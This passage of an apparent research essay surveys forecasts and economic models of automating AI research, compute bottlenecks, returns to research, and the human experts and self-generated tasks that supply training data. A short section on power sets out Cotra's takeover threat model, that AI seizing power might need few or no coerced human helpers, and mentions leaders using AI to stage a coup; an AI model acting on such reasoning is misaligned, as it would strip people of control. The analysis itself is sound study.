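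Cotra expects research adequacy within a couple of years, though she thinks that agents left alone today would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. The milestone could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within a year of parity, because parity would mean millions of AI researchers, compared with thousands of human ones today.

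*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although its second milestone also requires AI to reach parity in everything relevant to winning wars. It warns against reading the gap between two medians as the expected wait, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances push the later median further out.

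Cotra expects production to follow so soon because the AI systems developed by automated research would learn new skills, including mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need.

### Objections to the order and the timing

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes that step. He accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that the result would soon be good at everything else. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, whereas for most jobs the available text only describes the work. He compares learning from such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Being able to learn from less data doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He also argues that a laboratory can't simulate what it needs, because it can't check the simulation against a world it hasn't yet dealt with.

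If Reed is right, companies would have to use AI in chip factories before it could learn to run them, and production would be automated only as fast as companies deployed it there. His argument is weaker against the software loop, where laboratories have the data and can test the results. He calls his own claims bombastic and concedes that an AI that learned quickly enough on the job would answer them. But he responds that researchers couldn't develop such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

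The journalist Timothy B. Lee worries instead that robots are hard to build and maintain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra discuss when AI could sustain and expand its own population without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

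Lee points out that human hands are extremely sensitive and that a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be of little use. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that sufficiently capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware.

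The supply of robots also matters. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, so the limit isn't immediate. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

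People may also keep doing the manual work in the production loop. Lee can imagine AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. *The industrial explosion* likewise predicts that AI-directed manual work will come before fully autonomous factories, and that it will enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor before human limits stop the growth. During that period, AI could make chip production grow faster, but production could still stop completely without human workers.

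It is also hard to say where production ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked how anyone could separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy, since someone has to mine the ores and organise the transport. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do most of these jobs. That explains how the work might get done, but not where production ends. Lee thinks automating 99% of a job still leaves a person at the mine in Chile to do the last 1%.

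### Who would hold power

The kind of explosion affects who controls it. In a software explosion, power goes to whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms. Davidson and colleagues think such an explosion would most likely happen in the United States, and that one country or even one company could get far ahead. They mention the risk of the project's leaders using AI to stage a coup.

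An AI-technology explosion would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some indirect power, because progress would depend on their chip industries. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy. Countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have a better chance of taking part, and the paper suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democracies.

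The broad sharing of power that Forethought associates with a full-stack explosion is more plausible in the gradual scenario, where software alone doesn't put anyone far ahead. If a large software explosion comes before the industrial one, the company that won it could negotiate with chip makers and mining companies from a very strong position, or help a government take them over.

If Reed is right that AI can learn most work only from records of people and businesses doing it, some power would shift to whoever holds those records, because the laboratories would need them. He thinks Europe, with its long history of science and industry, could benefit.

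The number of people AI still depends on also affects the risk that AI systems themselves take power. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a takeover might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers. At production supremacy it would need none, and she expects that every country would by then rely on an entirely automated military.

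## Inputs that AI can multiply and inputs that stay fixed

A company that wants one year of rapid software progress may manage with the chips it already has. If it wants the same pace for twenty years, it will probably need many more, and then it matters whether AI or people make them. Economists who study growth distinguish accumulable inputs from fixed ones. Applied to AI, an *accumulable input* is one that AI's own output can increase during the period a claim covers, and a *fixed input* is one that it can't. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, applies the same idea to labour, which it counts as accumulable if reinvested output can increase its stock.

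A fixed input can still grow. If human workers double the world's supply of chips in a year without any help from AI, chips still count as a fixed input for that year.

### Growth theory and the supply of researchers

Much of this work starts from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains its central equation, in which more researchers make technology improve faster but each new idea is harder to find than the last. With a constant number of researchers, growth would slow. Jones suggested that growth had continued because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Even then, labour could accumulate in a sense, but only as fast as people could raise and educate children.

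AI could add researchers much faster. If new software halves the computation that a research agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents. Ord multiplies compute by efficiency to get the amount of AI labour, then substitutes it for human researchers in Jones's equation. Growth can then accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, took the same step in 1985. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour, because it adds researchers without making them cleverer.

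In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) focuses on what could hold research back. As under Amdahl's law, the slow tasks limit how much a laboratory gains from speeding up the others. In Jones's model, a small improvement in research machines, which include AI, speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of the research budget. If they account for a quarter of spending, making them 1% better speeds up progress by 0.25%. Their share also shrinks as they improve, because a larger part of the budget goes to tasks that still need people.

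### The accumulable-input test

These models suggest a test for where the boundary of AI R&D should lie. An input must be inside the boundary if the claimed growth depends on an increase in that input and people would otherwise have to supply the increase.

Both conditions matter. A data centre needs electricity every day, but another year of software progress may not require more of it, in which case the power station can stay outside the boundary. The removal test puts the power station inside, because research would soon stop if the station's staff walked out. The accumulable-input test covers only additional supplies, so a claim of automation can pass it even if the research still depends on people to keep everything running.

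Fixed inputs such as chips matter only to claims about growth. Someone who says that AI now does all of a laboratory's research needn't mention chips, but she must mention them if she adds that progress will therefore accelerate without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two claims. It calls R&D automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. It calls acceleration self-sustaining only when AI can produce it without any growth in outside inputs, including human labour and training compute. A laboratory could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

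### When software accelerates on the same chips

A small model shows when progress needs more chips. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, C the quantity of chips and R the total research input. Software improves at the following rate, where ^ marks a power:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling research makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate from the same research.

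Once AI has replaced the human researchers, research input has two ingredients. One is AI labour, which depends on both chips and software (C × S). The other is experiment compute, which depends on chips alone. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on AI labour:

R = (C × S)^α × C^(1 − α) = C × S^α

Putting this into the first equation gives:

growth rate of S = θ × C^λ × S^(αλ − β)

If C is constant, growth accelerates only if αλ/β exceeds 1. At exactly 1, growth is steady, and below 1, software keeps improving but more and more slowly.

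Suppose, for illustration, that λ and β are both 1 and α is 0.6. Then αλ/β is 0.6, so software progress can't accelerate if the chip supply stays constant. The growth rate is proportional to C × S^(−0.4), and each tenfold gain in S cuts the growth rate to about 40% of its former value (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4).

If chips grow by 30% a year, growth in S settles at the rate where the extra chips exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That rate is 75% a year, because 0.4 times it must equal 30%. These are continuous rates, so S slightly more than doubles each year. The table starts from that rate and shows what happens if the chip supply keeps growing and if it stops growing.

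| | Chips constant | Chips growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first tenfold gain in software | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Time for the second tenfold gain | 12.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Growth rate after both gains | 12% a year | 75% a year |

Someone who claims only that software will become ten times as efficient within six years can leave chip production outside the boundary. But software can keep improving at 75% a year only with ever more chips, so anyone who claims that this will happen without people has to include chip production.

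Revenue from AI can also increase the supply of chips. If, in this example, every 1% improvement in software earned the company enough to buy more than 0.4% more chips, growth would accelerate. Chips would then be accumulable, because AI output would be increasing their supply, but people would still be making them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes loops of this kind, in which revenue pays for more compute and data. These loops can accelerate progress without automating the chip industry, so acceleration doesn't show that AI has replaced the people who work in it.

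### Estimates of the returns to research

αλ/β is hard to measure. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the return to research, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Epoch AI estimated the return in five fields. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports the central estimates and explains why most of them are only loosely relevant to today's AI.

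| Field | Return to research | Difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs don't use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Solvers don't typically use deep learning |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training, not of running the system |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data training needs, not how much computation |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 | Solvers don't typically use deep learning |

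Image recognition is the closest match, but its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning, which is a weak measure of how good those researchers were or how many chips they had.

Eth and Davidson think the return for AI software as a whole is higher, perhaps 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. Davidson and colleagues use 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) for the software loop, an estimate from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. This estimate already corrects for limited experiment compute, so multiplying it by α would count that limit twice.

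The figures in the table have no such correction, and all of them come from years in which researchers also had growing computing power. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the extra hardware may have produced much of the progress. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, counting only the researchers understates the effort and makes the return look too high. Even if 1.4 were the right value of λ/β for image recognition, an α of 0.6 would bring αλ/β down to 0.84, below the threshold. Acceleration would require α above about 0.71.

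A company's spending gives a rough estimate of α, because the weight of each research input equals its share of spending if the company divides its budget well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this method and cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. An α of one third would mean that λ/β had to exceed 3. But the cost of training models isn't the same as a research budget, and a company with very cheap AI labour might organise its research differently, so one third isn't a reliable estimate of α.

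In its own calculation, the same paper treats the return to research as about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. It finds that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude after the index had risen by 16 points, or about 9% per point. Self-reports of this kind probably exaggerate, so the true figure may be lower. However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising.

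Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that historical returns can settle the question, because they come from human research teams that grew gradually. Automation might produce millions of researchers at once, and they would be useful only if they could divide up the work without repeating it, since making the same discovery twice adds no value.

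Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for coordinating research, such as software that manages teams of agents. If it improves as quickly as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion might take longer, or automation might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, a historical return below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a set time to see at what size they start duplicating each other's work.

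### When more researchers can't replace experiments

The formula for R assumes that AI labour can always make up for a shortage of experiment compute, though less and less efficiently. With enough labour, research input can therefore grow without limit, even if compute stays fixed. Many people who work on AI would object that labour can't fully replace running experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula for R has an elasticity of exactly 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one caps the output that can be gained by adding more of the other.

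With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research input is R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E), where L is labour and E is experiment compute. If both start at 1, R is 1. With E fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises R to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount can raise it above 2. Since λ is at most 1, unlimited AI researchers could at most double the pace of software progress, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would then slow it again.

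*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which progress accelerates without limit when chips are constant. In the notation used here, λ/β must exceed 1 if the elasticity is above 1, and αλ/β must exceed 1 if the elasticity is exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

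They tried to measure the elasticity with 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs were probably good substitutes. The first version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation itself got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

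The two answers imply opposite conclusions about a software intelligence explosion, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt, because it implies that training took 75% of the compute, while Epoch AI, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The first version has somewhat better data, but it leaves out the possibility that larger models need larger experiments, which is the main reason to worry about compute.

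Some models avoid the problem by leaving out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, and acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion that its model predicts.

### Erdil and Barnett's objection and Davidson's reply

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that a shortage of compute could quickly end a software explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they looked at other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett said this was low enough to end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

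Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He couldn't tell how the tenfold figure was derived, so he reconstructed the argument by calculating how much unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress if compute stayed constant. The ceilings below assume equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress |
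|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| About 0.7 (manufacturing) | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

When the elasticity is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects. An elasticity of 0.83 allows progress to become 32 times as fast, and 0.91 allows about 1,000 times, though an economist who measured these values in two studies might reasonably call them similar. Davidson also points out that economists usually estimate elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Applying those estimates to a millionfold increase in AI labour is a huge extrapolation.

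He considers a ceiling below ten implausible for AI research. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, while a washing machine factory has far less to gain from such changes. He also notes that the economic estimates are about adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

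These arguments suggest that manufacturing is a poor guide, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values imply ceilings he finds hard to believe, so someone who finds a ceiling of six believable has little reason to accept his range.

The more important disagreement is over how much compute experiments need. Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can keep running more experiments. In the small model, experiments would then benefit from software as much as labour does. Research input would be C × S instead of C × S^α, and software progress would accelerate if λ/β > 1, regardless of α. At a return of 1.4, it would accelerate.

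That works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a constant size. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, the advantage disappears, because a laboratory with better algorithms also trains more capable models, and its experiments have to grow with them. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible experiments near that scale has fallen, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

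This is good evidence that researchers don't need a constant supply of frontier-scale experiments. It is weaker evidence that they could manage without growth in compute, because total compute rose throughout the period. Gundlach and colleagues, whose research *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses, find that pretraining algorithms have been improving 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new algorithms help mainly with very large training runs, a laboratory that can't enlarge its runs may get much less out of its research. Alternatively, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected more compute, and would have found different ones if they had expected no more chips.

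Davidson thinks compute probably won't prevent the early stages of a software explosion but could well slow it after effective compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. The laboratories could provide better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

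### How the time period changes the answer

Whether an input is fixed depends on how long AI has to increase it. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except algorithms constant because they are interested in what happens soon after AI replaces researchers. That is reasonable over a few months, given the delays in the two chip loops, but over ten years AI could contribute to new chips and new factories.

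A longer period therefore makes more inputs accumulable, but the claim usually needs more of them too. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the return is only 0.7, so progress slows down. If the first doubling of software takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months with no new chips. A claim about the first year could therefore leave chip production outside the boundary even though the condition for acceleration fails. Over five or ten years at the same return, more chips would matter a great deal.

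Time also affects how well inputs can replace each other. Davidson notes that long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher than short-run ones, and offers an explanation that Charles Jones proposed in 2003. A company that suddenly has many more workers can't use them well at first, but eventually finds methods that suit the new balance of labour and equipment. Human organisations may need years for this. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might need only days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for results if the new methods required long experiments.

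Some waiting may be unavoidable. Ord calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the *generation time*. If every generation took three months, there would be only four a year, however large each improvement was. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it couldn't approach infinity by a particular date, as it does in the small model when αλ/β exceeds 1, unless the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite progress, and he takes the infinity as a sign that the equations must stop fitting reality at some point.

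Even a little automation outside software research can matter over several years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. People still do 95% of the work outside software research when the simulation begins, so the result is not evidence that software alone could achieve the same growth.

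## Human text, labels and expert feedback

The growth equation for AI software has terms for research labour and chips but none for training data, much of which people still supply. They have already written an enormous amount of text, including books, web pages and code, and they write more every year. They also provide feedback and custom tasks, either as users of AI products or as paid experts.

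Text that companies have already collected is a stock, because a laboratory with a copy can keep training later models on it even if nobody writes another word. New writing and commissioned work are flows. If the next model needs legal exercises that no lawyer has written yet, the laboratory has to wait for lawyers to write them. Under the accumulable-input test, old text is therefore outside the boundary, but the lawyers are inside it if the claimed progress requires more of their exercises.

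A laboratory can keep the exercises it buys, as it can with text, but exercises stop being useful sooner. A model that already solves an exercise every time learns almost nothing from doing it again. Stronger models therefore need harder exercises, which helps explain why laboratories keep buying them.

### When the text runs out

Developers could exhaust the stock of public human text as early as 2028, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B*. The text would still be there, but developers would have trained on all of it. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 shows why this matters:

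prediction error = F + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and F is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, even if the laboratory buys more chips.

A few more years of human writing would barely help, because if b is 0.3, halving the last term takes ten times as much text. New writing is more useful for keeping models up to date on recent events.

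### Synthetic text

One substitute for human text is text that models write themselves. A model can turn a textbook chapter into questions and answers, or explain how two documents are related. But models can get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, an effect called model collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 that found this effect.

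Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents could not learn it. The fact survives if every generation of models also trains on the original documents. The only remaining human input is then text that the laboratory already has.

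Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a model without any natural data. They started with two small, untrained models. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The program writer was rewarded when its programs moved the learner further in the direction it had recently been improving. As the researchers used more computation, the learner steadily improved at predicting text, images, speech and music, at a rate comparable to that of models trained directly on such data.

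Choosing programs at random worked much less well. The researchers found arithmetic sequences among 164 million random programs, but no Fibonacci or geometric sequences. The trained program writer had produced both by round 512. The learner learned more about text and code from artificial grammars, but less about images and sound.

The experiment used tiny models, with fewer than 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers chose the training settings using some natural data. Their explanation may matter more than the scores. They split the formula's data term into two parts. One covers structure that occurs everywhere, such as repetition and hierarchy, and a computer can generate unlimited examples of it. The other covers facts about a particular world, which they say "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

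### AI feedback in place of human ratings

Chatbots learned much of their manner from human ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses it to judge which answer is less harmful. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness in that work.

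A list of principles contains very little human text, but one list can guide millions of judgements. Toner and colleagues report that companies also use AI judges at massive scale in safety training and in grading solutions. But an AI judge also depends on human text for the meaning of words such as "harmful", and its ability limits what a model can learn from it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, identifies this limit for tasks whose answers no program can check. It also describes an earlier method that trains a model against its previous version, using a set of reference answers. That method provably converges on those answers, so the model can't go beyond them.

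Two recent systems are designed to remove the limit. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge together with the model that sets the tasks and the model that solves them. *G-Zero* (2026) has no external judge. One model proposes questions with hints, and the training signal reflects how hard a question is and how informative the hint is. The paper concludes that such systems could align themselves "completely independent of human ground truth". That seems too strong, because the method improves existing language models, which learned from human text, and an internal signal can't show whether people would prefer the new answers.

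### Checkable answers and self-set tasks

A program can check some answers directly, by running code against tests or comparing the solution to a maths problem with the known result. Reinforcement learning on such problems needs no human ratings, but people usually choose the problems and provide the correct answers.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human problem set as well. They had an existing language model both write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle had a program, an input and an output, and the model had to work out one from the other two. Before accepting a puzzle, their system ran the program twice to check that it worked and gave the same output both times.

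The model earned a reward for setting puzzles that it could solve only sometimes. A puzzle it solved in a quarter of its attempts scored 0.75, and one it always or never solved scored zero. The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input, and said the method would have worked without it.

The table compares the result with systems trained on human-selected problems. All started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, but not always the same version.

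| System | Human-selected training problems | Coding score | Maths score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average, and its maths score rose by 15 points although it practised only on code, but the systems trained on many human-selected maths problems did better at maths. The gain grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion.

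"Zero data" means no new data for this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from human text and code, and people had written the Python interpreter and the rules for a valid puzzle. But these are all stocks, so Absolute Zero could run for another month without anyone writing a new puzzle. It therefore passes the accumulable-input test for the skills it trains.

### Why self-set tasks sometimes fail

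Many similar systems have collapsed during training. To find out why, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied two parts of the process separately. One was a filter that admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The other was the reward, which the model received either for getting the correct output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same task. They ran the tests in Python and in a much simpler language whose programs always give a single, unambiguous number.

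| Reward for solving | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Even a model that never saw the correct outputs improved with the filter. Without it, a model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Rewarding correct outputs didn't help in Python either, because the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, leaving no stable answer to learn. In the simple language, where output couldn't vary between runs, accuracy stayed near its starting level.

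When the filter admitted 5% of the faulty tasks, the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests fell only when the filter admitted a much larger share, so a laboratory that watched only its test scores could miss the early signs of the problem. Even with a working filter, learning eventually levelled off because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to set.

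This is encouraging for coding, where the filter can be a few lines of software that someone writes once. Nobody has an equally reliable filter for legal advice. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-set tasks to agents that search for information, and these agents match or beat strong systems trained on human-selected questions. But they still need documents to search. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system called SPICE similarly draws its tasks from human-written documents, and describes fully self-driven improvement as an open problem.

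### Training environments that AI builds

A training environment might imitate an accounting program, for example. The company employee who generated about a thousand environments showed that AI can write most of the code, but people still have to supply the knowledge of what the job involves and what counts as doing it well.

Grading is the harder part. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that software engineering was an exception because a computer can test whether code works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed grading criteria. The article follows Katya, a writer who joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria. Each task took hours. The client paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled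 it.

Automatic graders can also be wrong. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and a review of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. If expert-made tests of ordinary code contain that many faults, a thousand machine-made environments probably need a lot of checking, although other AI systems could do some of it.

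### What laboratories pay for

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluate models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a summary of The Information's reporting (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

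The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $135 per contractor per day. Advertised rates can be much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that rate for a civil rights attorney, and the advertisement Katya answered offered copywriters $45 an hour and up. Suppliers also want doctors, engineers and researchers with doctorates.

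The six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to Forbes figures in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to find more customers, including Chinese developers. 虎嗅网 describes a market within China for records of people using software. A record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task about 10,000 yuan. Buyers now test whether a dataset improves a model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. Some suppliers reportedly sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so laboratories may be paying the price of human-made data for AI output.

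These sums are small compared with the cost of chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 17 times what all the model developers together paid Mercor in six months. Mercor has large competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI, so total spending on human data is higher. We also can't infer much from a low price about how much progress would slow without the experts, since a cheap input can be hard to replace.

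Whether these contractors are doing AI R&D depends on the definition. Toner and colleagues include data collection, so under their definition a lawyer who writes grading criteria for a model is doing AI R&D. In Cotra's removal test, the company fires its technical staff but can keep buying the lawyer's work, so it could pass the test while thousands of people outside the company still produced its training data.

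### Will AI always need people's data?

The argument that human data is only a temporary convenience starts with board games. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero became superhuman by playing only against itself. Zhao and colleagues add that a system cleverer than people may learn little from the tasks they write. AI research seems well suited to learning without human data, because a laboratory can test a new training method by running it.

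Unlike Go, most work has no rules that determine who has succeeded, which weakens the comparison with board games. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that no model inherently knows how professionals carry out a task or how a particular company wants it done. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing a $750 million investment in the company, so he has a financial interest in this claim. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Mercor seems to be betting that such environments will replace some of the feedback it sells.

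Foody is right that such knowledge has to come from outside the model, but it doesn't always have to come from people hired to write it down. An agent working inside a company can see how the company handles an invoice, and an automated laboratory can measure the properties of a new material. To learn facts about the world, AI may eventually need access to instruments and workplaces more than it needs experts. In the meantime, much of what an agent could observe at work is people doing their jobs, so people would still supply data but wouldn't be paid separately for it.

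Preferences are different, because they are facts about people. A model may predict them very well from old text, and that may be enough for most purposes. But tastes change, and new products create choices nobody has faced. Only people can confirm a prediction about what they want.

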